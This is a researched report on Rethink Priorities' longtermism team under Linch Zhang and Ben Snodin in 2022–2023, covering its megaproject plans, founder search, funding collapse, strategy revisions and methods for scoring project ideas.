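# Ben Snodin and Rethink Priorities' longtermism team, 2022–2023: its plans, its search for promising projects, and its results

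## The team, its first year and Snodin's part in it

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018. It belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and much of its research is advice for the movement's grantmakers. *Rethink Priorities' 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) reports 58 permanent staff and expected spending of about $7.5 million that year. Animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of the organisation's research time, and global health and surveys made up most of the rest.

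Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually care a great deal about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because either would also take away whatever later generations might have had. Standard examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control.

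At the end of 2021 the movement seemed to have more money than good projects to spend it on. In its plans for 2022, Rethink Priorities hoped to help solve this "funding overhang" and to build a larger longtermist research team. When Abraham Rowe was recruiting for the organisation in March 2022 (*Rethink Priorities' Operations team is expanding*, 2022), it had grown from around 15 staff to around 40 in little more than a year and had an initiative to incubate longtermist "megaprojects". The new General Longtermism team took on this incubation work, which meant developing project ideas, finding founders and supporting them while they started.

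### Who was on the team, and who led it

Linch Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities since October 2020, led the team from its start in January 2022. Ben Snodin joined in February as senior researcher, along with Renan Araújo as researcher and Max Räuker as a research fellow. Räuker left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Davidsen Buhl joined as research assistant in August, and three more fellows, Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien, followed in September. The fellowships were temporary junior posts that also served as training. In an application for money to hire another fellow, Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that Kraprayoon had since joined the team's staff and that O'Brien had gone to its sister team, AI Governance and Strategy.

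Snodin had a PhD from Oxford in DNA nanotechnology, the use of DNA to build very small structures, and had spent five years in finance as a quantitative analyst. He then became a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of existential risk, according to his 2023 profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He now goes by Benedict Bruckamp on the forum, but he signed his work for Rethink Priorities as Snodin.

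Snodin took over from Zhang in early 2023. The handover came between December 2022, when Zhang still expected to make the final call on the next year's strategy, and 8 May 2023, when Snodin published the strategy in a post for Rethink Priorities (2023). By then the team had been renamed the Existential Security team, and Zhang had moved to a research agenda of his own. In December 2023 Snodin wrote in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* that he had led the incubation work for "a little over half a year", which fits a date in the spring. Zhang explained in a comment on the strategy that he had never really wanted to be a manager or thought himself an unusually good fit for it, and that health and personal problems had left him too little time for the job. He is now a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. In 2022 Snodin co-led a separate project, EA Pathfinder, and not the longtermism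 team.

The fullest account of the first year is Zhang's own, *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022* (Zhang 2022), which describes the team's costs and work without trying to judge either. From January to the end of November, the team put in about 54.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) months of research, an average of about five people working full time. It spent about $721,000, or roughly $13,200 per FTE month. Of the total, $542,000 was direct cost, mostly pay, and $179,000 was overhead for operations.

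### Megaprojects on paper, smaller projects in practice

The team's main purpose was to help people create megaprojects faster and better. The team used "megaproject" to mean a project with a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its secondary purpose was "strategic clarity", meaning research on which intermediate goals people who want to improve the long-term future should pursue.

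The team planned to work backwards from what the world ought to have in five to twenty years to what someone could do now to bring it about. That could mean recommending a grant, doing further research, or starting a small organisation that might one day become very large. The team would spend most of its effort working "project-first". It would pick ideas that looked good on the assumption that an ideal founder existed, use feasibility studies to narrow them to between five and ten, and only then recruit. On the side, it would also work "founder-first", listing impressive people and looking for projects to suit them.

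It also meant to give practical help to organisations that others had already started. To that end, Zhang urged Rethink Priorities to set up a Special Projects team, which would give new and outside projects operational support and a legal home. He claimed little credit beyond saying that such a team should exist. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing Special Projects* named refuges for civilisation and early-warning forecasting as examples of what the new team might support. Zhang was pursuing both ideas himself.

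The team moved away from this plan within months. Zhang described its main focus in practice as "somewhat scalable entrepreneurial longtermist projects", and its second focus as whatever research looked especially valuable at the time. He said the team moved to smaller projects because it found cost-effective-seeming ones much easier to identify than large ones, and because some members preferred small ones. Outsiders had also criticized the "megaproject" label.

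All of this came before the loss of funding in November. In his May 2023 strategy, Snodin attributed the decision to give up megaprojects to the new funding landscape. But he conceded in the same document that most of the ideas the team had liked best in 2022 "were not really 'mega'" and looked useful even at a small scale. Most likely, the search for ideas had already forced the change, and the shortage of money made it official. This matters for judging the original plan, because it had run into trouble while money was still plentiful.

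The team spent some of the year choosing among ideas, using a scoring model and a series of short investigations called speedruns. It spent much of the rest on projects that individual members ran.

### Nanotechnology

Snodin's first task was to finish a study he had begun at the Future of Humanity Institute. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022), published on 2 May, made a case for preparing for a form of nanotechnology that may turn out to be impossible. He had done about nine months of full-time work on the subject over twenty months.

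By "advanced nanotechnology" he meant something far beyond the products that carry the name today: machinery on the scale of billionths of a metre that assembles small molecules into a wide range of cheap, high-performance goods, very quickly. The most concrete vision of it is atomically precise manufacturing, which originated with Eric Drexler. Snodin divided that vision into three grades:

- Core: tiny machines that join small molecules into useful products with every atom in its place. Nature already has these. Ribosomes, the protein-making machines in living cells, are an example.
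- Complex: the same, but with very stiff parts that work in a vacuum, perform many operations a second and feed a chain of larger and larger assembly systems. Snodin put the chance that this is feasible at about 50%.
- Consequential: a complex system that can also make a wide range of goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product in three days or less. He guessed 5 to 25%.

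Other designs might reach the same power by another route, so for advanced nanotechnology of any kind he went up to 20 to 70%.

If the technology did arrive in the next twenty years, and before AI had transformed the economy, he thought there was about a 70% chance that the effects would be dramatic. Ordinary people might become able to make nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. States might build weapons more likely to end civilisation than their current ones, though they might also replace their current ones with something less dangerous. Better and cheaper computers could bring transformative AI forward. He did not know whether these effects would be good or bad overall, so he advised against doing anything to speed the technology up.

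Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5%. He gave a 1 to 2% chance that it arrives by then without transformative AI coming first. For the case where AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses to get about 3%: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it by 2040. He called these figures "very made up and not stable", but his argument depends little on their being exact. It depends more on how neglected the subject was. By his count, the longtermist part of the movement had put at most half a person's time into it over the previous five years, and he wanted two or three people giving it at least half their time within three years.

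Snodin argued against waiting to start work on nanotechnology, even though he expected a long and visible period of development and thought the field had covered perhaps a tenth of the distance to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. He said some of the thinking has to happen in sequence, so a late start could not be made up just by adding people, and that whoever is already working on the subject when progress quickens may have unusual influence. This supports a small effort to monitor the field, which is about what he asked for. He also accepted that a reader who expects powerful AI soon could reasonably put AI safety first. For a researcher equally suited to nanotechnology, AI and biological risks, he would have ranked nanotechnology slightly below the other two.

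In November he and Buhl published a reading list of more than 40 articles for newcomers. Snodin introduced it in *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources* with the same appeal for more people. He had guessed in May that he would spend about a quarter of the following year on nanotechnology, with perhaps an even chance that he would hardly work on it at all. By then he was already spending most of his time on another project.

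### EA Pathfinder and Condor Camp

In *Mid-career people*, posted in late April, Snodin (2022) urged skilled people who sympathised with effective altruism to think hard about working in it. He presented the post as a message to his 2018 self, telling him to quit his job. He then founded EA Pathfinder with Claire Boine to help such people make the change. It took up most of his time from April to September, when he stepped back for personal reasons.

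Pathfinder worked with professionals with at least five years' experience. It offered them up to five career advice sessions each, coaching for problems such as impostor syndrome, mentored projects for people who wanted to prove themselves in a new field, peer groups, and introductions to employers. By December it had served or was serving 110 people, and it aimed to reach 166 more in 2023. Zhang gave no figure for how many participants had changed jobs. The organisation continued after Snodin's involvement ended and is now called Successif.

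Araújo's main project, Condor Camp, set out to find outstanding students in Brazil and interest them in longtermist causes. In the middle of 2022 it took 13 students to Cusco, Peru, for a ten-day pilot workshop. Participants went on to found the first effective altruism group at a Brazilian university, in São Paulo, and the country's first university group on AI safety. Zhang believed that much of this would not have happened without the camp. That is plausible because the groups were the first of their kind, but he did not compare the participants with similar students who did not attend. Rethink Priorities was still providing the camp's legal home in late 2023, according to Kieran Greig's *Rethink Priorities: Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year* (2023).

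So from April to July, two of the team's three permanent researchers worked mainly on finding and advising people. Neither project was a megaproject, but both gave the team some first-hand experience of starting an organisation.

### The search for founders

Zhang thought that having a great founder who suited the project was one of the most important conditions for success, especially when the team lacked the expertise to run a pilot itself. He tested this view on two ideas.

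One project was to build shelters in which a group of people could survive certain global catastrophes. Zhang wrote scoping papers, looked for someone to lead the project and recommended grants. One grant went to Tereza Fildrova, an architect in training, and led to a weekend meeting on shelters. Another went to an experienced engineer who wanted to see whether the work suited him. Zhang found nobody he considered an excellent fit to lead the full project, and he wasn't sure why. The movement might have lacked people with the right background, he might not have spent enough time searching, or he might have been overestimating how hard the project was. By December he no longer thought full construction was worth funding, because he now expected powerful AI sooner and there was less money.

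The early-warning forecasting centre went better. In March 2022 Zhang proposed a small agency to try to detect pivotal moments before they arrived, so that people could respond in time. A reader, Alex D, replied enthusiastically. He had worked on intelligence about epidemics and cyber threats, and had experience in forecasting and management. The two met weekly for months to plan a new organisation, tentatively named Farpoint, with Alex D as its head and Zhang as a light-touch adviser.

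At the end of the year, Farpoint was still looking for funds. Zhang considered it a tentative success but doubted that anyone could repeat it. That doubt seems justified, since the founder found the idea by reading a forum post. Zhang also tried to build a general system for matching founders with projects, but made little progress.

### The collapse in funding

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders funded the Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker, went bankrupt in November 2022. Technology shares, which made up much of the wealth behind effective altruism's other funding, had been falling all year. Zhang estimated that the two together had cut the movement's total funds to a quarter of their January level, though he said he had not worked this out rigorously.

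A fall of that size hurts the biggest plans most. When money is short, each grant has to meet a higher standard, and a project that needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year is competing with many cheaper ones. Expensive pilots also became less appealing. Zhang concluded that the movement should make megaprojects a lower priority, except perhaps for a few of the best, and that research into them was therefore less valuable.

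The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. But Zhang, alongside his job, had recommended 16 grants of the Future Fund's money to ten people and groups, and he now considered the legal and moral standing of those grants very uncertain. He spent part of the aftermath trying to help the recipients.

In December he thought the team had two leading options. It could keep researching new longtermist projects, but smaller and cheaper ones, or it could merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team and work on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

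## The plan for 2023 and its revision after a month

The team chose the first of those two options. It had spent much of the time from November 2022 to March 2023 rethinking its strategy, including about three months comparing directions, and helping people start longtermist projects remained every member's first choice throughout. Rethink Priorities published Snodin's resulting strategy on 8 May 2023. It covered April to October, so the team had already been following it for a month. Five weeks later he revised it so that the team would work only on AI, which brought the team much closer to the other option.

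### A question asked while planning

On 11 February, during this planning, Snodin posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it now appears under the name Bruckamp. He asked for the best examples of "object-level" work that longtermists had done or inspired and that had "concretely and legibly reduced existential risk". Object-level work addresses a risk itself rather than building the movement. He imagined someone trying to convince a sceptical friend that people can improve the long-run future by deliberately looking for ways to reduce such risks. This ruled out examples of people who had lowered a risk for other reasons, or of longtermists making more people think about the subject. When a reader asked why he wanted to know, he said it would help his motivation, his beliefs about how tractable the work was, and his efforts to make the case to others.

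Nobody gave a clear example. The reader who answered most fully chose AI safety, but conceded that it was hard to show that any work there had reduced the risk, because the field was immature and the danger came from systems more powerful than any that existed. This reader pointed to a better understanding of the threats, research on what happens inside AI models, and the safety and governance teams at most of the leading AI companies. Another reader replied that longtermists might have made things worse, since their money and talent had helped to build DeepMind and OpenAI. Others suggested a British think tank's influence on government policy, research on feeding people through a nuclear winter with foods such as seaweed, and a 2021 United Nations report that used longtermist language.

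Snodin found it hard to tell whether the AI examples had reduced existential risk. He thought this might be because he did not understand well enough how AI could cause a global catastrophe. He also had the impression that some people with relevant knowledge thought technical safety work could not achieve much at the time.

In the comments, readers argued over whether the lack of examples mattered. One wrote that a movement that quotes figures like a 17% risk this century, but cannot measure how its work lowers them, should at least reconsider its approach. Another answered that this can't be measured, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once and so there is no rate to observe. That is right, but it doesn't help a team find out whether its work is useful. In the May strategy, Snodin set targets for things the team could count, such as memos and launches, but none for the amount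 of risk removed.

### How the team meant to spend its time

Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araújo were to work on the plan full time from mid-May. They would spend 65% of their time on longtermist entrepreneurship, 25% on strategic clarity research and 10% on whatever came up. The team had no strong collective view about which longtermist priorities mattered most, so it leaned towards a portfolio that would look good from several plausible longtermist outlooks, though all of its work would aim to reduce existential risk from one source or another. It expected to grow more slowly than in 2022 and to treat the year as an experiment to find out which activities were most useful and what it was good at.

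"Longtermist entrepreneurship" meant getting new projects and organisations started. The team gave four arguments for it:

- It could have a large impact.
- The effective altruism movement had badly neglected it.
- Rethink Priorities had a strong operations team, which might give it an advantage.
- It would make the organisation's longtermist work more varied, given that the AI Governance and Strategy team already existed.

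Others had tried the same thing not long before, which weakens the argument that the work was neglected. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan, who ran it, closed it mainly for staffing reasons, but also because of some doubt about its value. Hundreds of people had expressed interest, but only one to three dozen had a background in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. Ten people took part in a ten-week fellowship, and one of them got a funded project. The organisers also tried to match 15 ideas with founders, but only one idea reached the stage of assessing candidates.

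They found some encouragement in the fact that 24% of the 50 people they approached about leading someone else's project idea applied. They concluded that somebody should probably do this work, but said they would be sceptical of an incubator whose team lacked experience in the area where it wanted to start projects. Snodin's team were generalists. The field was still fairly empty in 2023, partly because the work is hard.

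The strategic research was meant for the wider movement, particular decision-makers who wanted an answer, and the team itself. Snodin thought there was too little research of this kind, and that in six months or more it might help the team choose projects. The team planned to begin with questions about the movement's growth: what kind of movement people should want, how cautious they should be about expanding it, and what past efforts had achieved. People at two recent conferences had been enthusiastic about the idea, and the team had some experience from Condor Camp. But Snodin worried that it would be easy to do this research badly and make little progress, "especially if the work is being done by a relatively junior team".

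The last 10% was for projects that a team member was very keen on and for unforeseen urgent work. Snodin cited the precedent of March 2020, when Rethink Priorities temporarily moved about half of its research staff to questions about COVID-19. He also said that much of the team's 2022 work could have fit this category, including nanotechnology, Condor Camp and the grants for shelters. The plan therefore left much less room for individual projects like those that had taken up much of the first year.

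### From an idea to a founder

The entrepreneurship programme had three components. One was project research, in which the team would collect ideas, rank them with a scoring model, and investigate the best in detail. The team wanted to find out how valuable each of these ideas was, and whether any had a fatal flaw or could do serious harm. It expected to abandon some at this point and write plans for the rest, each detailed enough for a founder to start from.

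Founder search meant using the team's contacts, public forms and forum posts, and possibly jobs or programmes at Rethink Priorities, to find people to carry out those plans. In the founder support stage that followed, the team might introduce co-founders to each other, advise on early fundraising and strategy, lend research assistants, or employ the founder for a time, while the Special Projects team handled operations.

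The team thought project research was probably its strength. It had little experience of launching projects, and Snodin wrote that the programme's success would depend heavily on good outside advice. He planned to put a lot of early effort into getting to know people who could give it. This was sensible, but it left the team dependent on others for two of the three components.

### Three ways of finding founders

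The first experiment was project-first and relied heavily on Mike McCormick. He had been a partner at a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*, and has worked since 2022 on grants, investments and new projects in AI security and global resilience. He had brought together a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects. The team understood that one of the group's main problems was a shortage of excellent, detailed ideas. McCormick was tentatively planning a meeting for July or August, and the team wanted to bring five such ideas to it.

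This looked like a good match, but Leung, Clifford and Kagan had found almost no longtermist ideas that suited people from ordinary start-ups, who tend to want a product, quick feedback and fast growth. The meeting was also uncertain. Snodin had partly allowed for that, since the team could show the same plans to founders it met elsewhere, and a 30 June deadline would help keep the research moving.

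The second experiment was a short founder-first search. Snodin thought a project chosen to suit a particular founder could do better than one that looked more promising on paper. He reasoned that the fit between founder and project plausibly matters as much as the choice of project, and that a brilliant idea with the wrong founder may achieve nothing or do harm. Zhang's experience with the forecasting centre and the shelters in 2022 supports this view.

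For the third experiment, the team hoped to hire one or two "founders in residence" within six months, on contracts of three to twelve months. Each would explore ideas and eventually start a project. A steady job would make the move less risky for people who could not otherwise afford it, and would give them time to understand the area properly and to feel that the project was their own. They might also be able to advise the team on the other two experiments.

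Snodin gave more space to the dangers. The post might attract people who were good at research but poor at building organisations. Rethink Priorities would be lending its name to someone who was free to pursue whatever they thought worthwhile, and paying a salary and operating costs before any project existed. Vetting could miss a bad hire, who could damage the organisation's culture. A shorter or lower-paid contract would reduce these problems, but it would also remove some of the security that made the offer attractive.

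When Rethink Priorities later applied for money to hire one such founder, it asked for a full twelve months. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, the funding site that hosted the application, doubted that the model worked. He had met a few founders in residence, mostly at venture capital firms, but knew of no breakout technology company that had started that way. He said Y Combinator, a start-up programme, seemed to have had poor results when it admitted founders without ideas. But he also said that Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator that finds people first and then gives them ideas, seemed to be doing fine.

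Snodin replied that the non-profit world might be different enough for the model to work there, and that a trial would teach them more than further theorising. That is a fair argument for one cheap trial, but a year's salary and costs for one person is not especially cheap. If a single founder failed, it would also be unclear whether the model or the person was the cause.

### The targets

For the first four months everyone would work on entrepreneurship. In August Buhl and Araújo would move to strategic research while Snodin and Kraprayoon carried on, and in November the team would stop to review. It aimed for:

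- five project memos by the end of June, at least as good as the short investigations it had published in February
- one piece of strategic clarity research by the end of October
- one promising new project launched by the end of October
- eleven public research outputs or project ideas by the end of the year, which could include the items above if they were not sensitive

Snodin also hoped that longtermist entrepreneurship would come to have several conferences a year and be a less risky career. He hoped the team would run a programme that others would want to copy, and that there would be so many good founders and detailed proposals that money became the main constraint. In May 2023 money was already the main thing stopping the team from hiring, though there were not yet that many good founders. For the other two parts of the plan, he hoped the team would train leading thinkers on longtermist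 strategy, and that the longtermism department would be ready to respond quickly to a crisis and would give creative researchers the kind of freedom he associated with Bell Labs.

### The revision of 12 June

The team narrowed its plan at a retreat in early June. Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araújo would now work only on the incubator. They dropped the strategic research, which they had not yet started, and the flexible time, though they would still change course for a strong enough reason. For the rest of 2023 they would help launch only projects related to AI. Zhang's separate research was unaffected.

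Snodin said the first two changes were made because the incubator was very ambitious and the team was small. This is convincing, especially as he had already doubted whether the team could do the strategic research well. He also said that most of the best projects the team had found so far were in AI, and that a narrower scope would let it build deeper expertise and better contacts. Some AI projects also seemed to have become more tractable, which Snodin attributed in December to greater public awareness of the risk from AI.

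He expected readers to wonder why a month-old strategy needed changing. He explained that the team had begun drafting it in February and acting on it in March, so they had two or three months of experience to draw on.

The narrower focus is harder to reconcile with the team's portfolio. In May the team had said it had no strong collective view about priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, published on 21 June, nine days after the revision, listed twenty project ideas. The team explained there that, given its researchers' average views, it had assumed AI made up a large majority of all existential risk, and it acknowledged that this had skewed the list heavily towards AI. So when Snodin said that the most promising projects were mostly about AI, he was partly reporting an assumption the team had made when comparing them.

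Five of the twenty ideas on the list were about biological risks rather than AI, and one of them, finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics, was in the team's tentative top five. The team still thought these ideas were good and hoped others would take them up. A four-person team can reasonably specialise and leave variety to the wider movement, but that is a different aim from running a portfolio of its own.

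The change also weakened the team's fourth argument for entrepreneurship, because both of Rethink Priorities' longtermist teams would now be working on AI. Their topics within AI overlapped too. The programme's public page, *Existential Security Incubation*, listed its focus as US policy and the governance of AI companies, and the sister team was already working on both. The sister team mainly did research, though, while this team was trying to start organisations.

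The team also knew some other subjects better than AI. Snodin had said in February that he might not understand well enough how an AI catastrophe would happen. In December he still thought focusing on AI had been a good decision, but he wrote that, compared with others in the field, the team was weaker on AI than on a subject like helping civilisation survive a disaster. The team was specialising to gain expertise, but it had only a few months left to use it.

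By the time Rethink Priorities applied for money to hire another research fellow, the team's main goal was to help launch one project by the end of November, a month later than it had planned in May.

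## How the team searched for promising projects, and what it published

The team searched for projects in 2022 and again in the spring of 2023. Both times it collected a few hundred ideas, scored them quickly and looked more closely at some. Buhl did much of this work and wrote most of what the team published about it. Snodin managed her in 2023 and commented on several drafts but was not an author.

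### The scoring model

In 2022 the team gathered ideas from existing lists and from conversations with experts, and added some of its own. It then removed duplicates and anything too vague, too hard to scale up or clearly of little value, which left just over 100 ideas. It ranked these with a weighted factor model, which rates each idea on several criteria and adds up the ratings, with some criteria counting more than others. Rethink Priorities listed five criteria: impact at scale, cost, tractability, the risk of doing harm, and whether the team was especially well placed to work on the project.

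For one idea and one scorer, the calculation is:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

Each r is the rating on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The ideas and numbers in the following example are invented. Idea A is ambitious and expensive, and idea B is modest. Ratings run from 1 to 5 and higher is always better, so a 5 for cost means the project is cheap.

| Criterion | Idea A | Idea B | Weights favouring impact | More even weights |
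|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Tractability | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Downside risk | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Comparative advantage | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| **Score of idea A** | | | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| **Score of idea B** | | | 3.3 | 3.45 |

A scores higher with the first set of weights and B with the second, although nobody has changed their mind about either idea. If a second scorer uses the first set and agrees with every rating except A's impact, which they put at 3, their score for A is 2.6. A's average then falls to 3.2, and B comes out ahead. You can't tell from the average that one person thinks A is clearly better and the other thinks it is clearly worse. That is a good reason to look further into ideas that divided the scorers as well as ideas with high scores, as the team did next.

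Another weakness of adding up ratings is that an idea can score well even if nobody can carry it out. Such a project achieves nothing, however cheap and safe it is, but with the first set of weights, cutting an idea's tractability from 5 to 1 lowers its score by only 0.4 points.

Zhang, who started the model, said it was hard to do well. Räuker and Araújo took it over from him, and Buhl and Araújo finished it and did most of the scoring. By December he thought it was nearly good enough to share, but the fall in funding had made it less useful.

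### Thirteen speedruns

The team then did the speedruns, spending 10 to 15 hours on each idea. According to Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, junior researchers in their first couple of months on the team did all of them, without expertise in the subject. The team wanted an acceptable sense of many projects rather than a good sense of a few, and to give its new staff practice. It chose topics by their scores, but also by the researchers' interests, how much work already existed and which decisions were urgent. It had planned at least 20 speedruns and had done 13 when it stopped to reassess after FTX collapsed.

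The team decided to publish three. Some of the rest were only useful internally, had grown into larger projects or would have taken too long to prepare. Others, on organisations for AI auditing and whistleblowing, stayed private. The team did not consider how promising a project looked when choosing what to publish, so the three are a better guide to how it worked than to its best ideas.

### Food in a nuclear winter

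One of the three, Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on food production, was Buhl's first attempt at research on the collapse of civilisation. A large nuclear war could fill the sky with enough smoke to block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, had identified ways to make up some of the loss, such as seaweed, protein extracted from leaves, and greenhouses. There had been few real-world tests of whether people could scale these up fast enough. Buhl asked whether the team should help start an organisation to run large pilots.

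She thought successful pilots might persuade governments to prepare food plans, or reveal problems that researchers could then fix. After a war, better plans would make the famine shorter and less severe. Less hunger would mean less fighting over food, and so a smaller chance that civilisation would collapse. She estimated the value of all this from four main inputs:

- The pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million.
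- The existential risk from nuclear war this century was about 0.18%.
- Good food plans would remove 5 to 30% of that risk.
- The chance that the pilots would lead to such plans was 15 to 60%.

The last two came from her intuition. She based the 0.18% partly on other researchers' work, which implied a 5% to 26% chance of a major nuclear war this century.

A simulation using these ranges gave a cost of about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. Her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The result changed every time she ran the simulation and was sometimes negative, so she took the median of 11 runs, leaving out the negative ones.

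The team had a rough standard of $500 million per 0.01 points and a stricter one of $100 million, so the project met only the first. But multiplying the midpoints of Buhl's ranges gives about $47 million, which would meet both. Results can differ this much when the ranges are wide and lopsided. Buhl was right to give the figure little weight, since even the choice of how to combine her guesses could change whether the project met the stricter standard.

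She concluded that somebody should probably run the pilots, but that Rethink Priorities should not try to launch a project for them. ALLFED had already run a few and wanted to run more, and a team at Penn State University had about $3 million for work on emergency food. She gave the idea only about a 10% chance of being among the ten best on the team's list.

ALLFED's staff commented on a draft, and their own estimates of cost-effectiveness were about 100 times as favourable as Buhl's. They disagreed most over how likely a full-scale nuclear war was to lead to an existential catastrophe, a question that a few days of reading could not have settled. ALLFED's range was 1 to 90%, and Buhl's was 0.12 to 2%. She suspected that the people ALLFED surveyed had considered all the effects of a war, while she had considered mainly the food shortages. A reader suggested that some people give higher figures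 because they expect powerful AI to lock in whatever values prevail after the war.

Buhl saw few ways for the project to do harm. The main one was that governments able to feed their people through a nuclear winter might try less hard to avoid a nuclear war. Another reader, who had analysed 145 countries, objected that national food plans would do more harm than good in 59 of them, because saving the economies of countries with poor social and economic indicators would give those countries more influence over the future. The objection depends entirely on that influence being bad, and the reader admitted to being quite unsure that it would be. The same reader estimated that protecting food supplies worldwide would be good on balance.

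### Protective equipment and prizes

Buhl had earlier studied better protective equipment for pandemics, such as cheap, comfortable full-body suits. She estimated that it would cost $27 million to reduce risk by 0.01 points, about a tenth of the figure for food. Rethink Priorities published this speedrun with a warning that a crucial input was "essentially a black box of deferral". Buhl had taken that input from two biosecurity specialists, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley, who thought such equipment could cut catastrophic biological risk by more than 1%. The tenfold gap is therefore weak evidence that the equipment was the better project. Here too she advised against starting a new project, because others with more expertise were already working on such equipment.

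She also spoke to Aman Patel, who led a group working on pandemic equipment. He was 80 to 90% confident that the biggest obstacle was a lack of buyers and that companies would develop the equipment if people wanted it. A reader who had worked on a prototype agreed that demand was the hard part. Patel's point about demand, which came from a conversation rather than the model, was probably the most useful part of the speedrun.

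The third speedrun, by Joe O'Brien, was about a very large prize for solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Using the Millennium Prizes in mathematics as a guide, he estimated that a reasonably successful contest might attract 175,000 hours of research. That works out at about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, or $570 if a $100 million prize drew the same interest. An adviser pointed out that a new contest would lack the Millennium Prizes' prestige. Another of the main obstacles was that nobody had a question worth that much money. Rethink Priorities published O'Brien's mildly favourable conclusion with a note that later feedback had made him slightly less positive.

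### Air safety

Fellows often followed a speedrun with a longer study. Kraprayoon looked at using ultraviolet light to kill germs in indoor air and found the case for installing it widely "reasonably convincing". He worked with 1Day Sooner, an advocacy group, on the report *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, which included recommendations for funders. They also sent a comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had asked for information on indoor air quality.

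Kraprayoon then worked with Rethink Priorities' survey team to study whether the American public would support the technology. The survey compared different names for it, such as "germicidal light" with "germicidal UV light" and "low wavelength light" with "far-UVC", while keeping the descriptions otherwise the same. Advocates could use the results to judge whether mentioning ultraviolet puts people off. Unlike most of the speedruns, this work produced new data.

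### The second search

Buhl opened the 2023 round on 28 March with a public call for ideas, *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* (2023). At the time, the team hoped to incubate two or three projects that year. Buhl wanted things that people could build rather than research questions. One reader suggested a television contest in which teams of "survivors" would try to rebuild modern technology from a manual, partly to learn what the manual had left out.

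The team ended up with about 300 ideas, roughly 80% of them from outside. Rethink Priorities described how it narrowed them down:

1. Three researchers scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, at about two minutes per idea.
2. One or two trusted people in each relevant field commented on the top ideas.
3. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and another checked the reasoning. The team discussed some of these with experts again.
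4. One researcher chose the ideas to publish and a tentative top five, leaving out sensitive projects.

The whole process took about 100 hours. If each of the three researchers spent two minutes on every idea, the scoring took about 30 hours, and the half-hour reviews took another 15. The team spent no more than about an hour on any one idea.

When a reader asked whether the team had considered cost-effectiveness, Buhl replied that the model favoured ideas with a low cost or a high "impact potential", meaning the impact of a project carried out really well, at about the 90th percentile. The team did not want to score the typical case because it expected most of its impact to come from rare, outstanding successes.

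This can greatly change how ideas rank. A hypothetical project that achieves 100 units of good in two attempts out of ten, and nothing in the other eight, averages 20 but scores 100 at the 90th percentile. A project that reliably achieves 40 units would score lower, even though its average is twice as high. Scoring ideas this way makes sense for a team that can find exceptional founders, but Zhang had already failed to find one for the shelters.

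Buhl said the ratings for impact potential were "basically just a guess". She withheld the scores because she thought people would take a ranking from a fairly well-respected research organisation too seriously, however many warnings came with it. Her worry was reasonable, but without the scores readers could not check how much the ranking depended on the weights.

### Twenty projects

The second search produced the list of twenty projects that the team published in June. Buhl wrote most of the post, and Kraprayoon wrote about half of the project descriptions. Rethink Priorities named these as the tentative top five:

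- **Security at leading AI companies.** The project would steer top cybersecurity specialists towards these companies, to make it harder for anyone to steal a powerful model.
- **Coordination between AI companies.** Someone would bring the companies together to agree on safety standards, which might ease the competitive pressure to cut corners.
- **People for AI policy.** New programmes would prepare people for government work on AI, especially in the United States. The team was interested in reaching undergraduates and conservatives.
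- **Moving researchers into AI safety.** The team thought there might be as many as 300 people making AI more capable for each one making it safer, and wanted to help some of them switch.
- **Buyers for pandemic defences.** The project would look for markets for products such as germicidal lamps and protective equipment, so that manufacturers could stay in business and bring prices down.

The last of these addressed the obstacle Patel had described. The other fifteen included alignment prizes, a database of AI accidents, a watchdog for biological laboratories and independent reviews of past grants. The food pilots were not on the list.

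The team estimated, very roughly, that it would drop about 40% of the ideas after another 5 to 10 hours of work on each, about the same rate as in late 2022. If it dropped ideas evenly across the list, eight of the twenty would go, including two of the top five. The team also expected that some of the ideas it had left out were much better than it had realised. The list was a useful set of candidates, but a founder would have needed to do much more research to safely pick a project from it.

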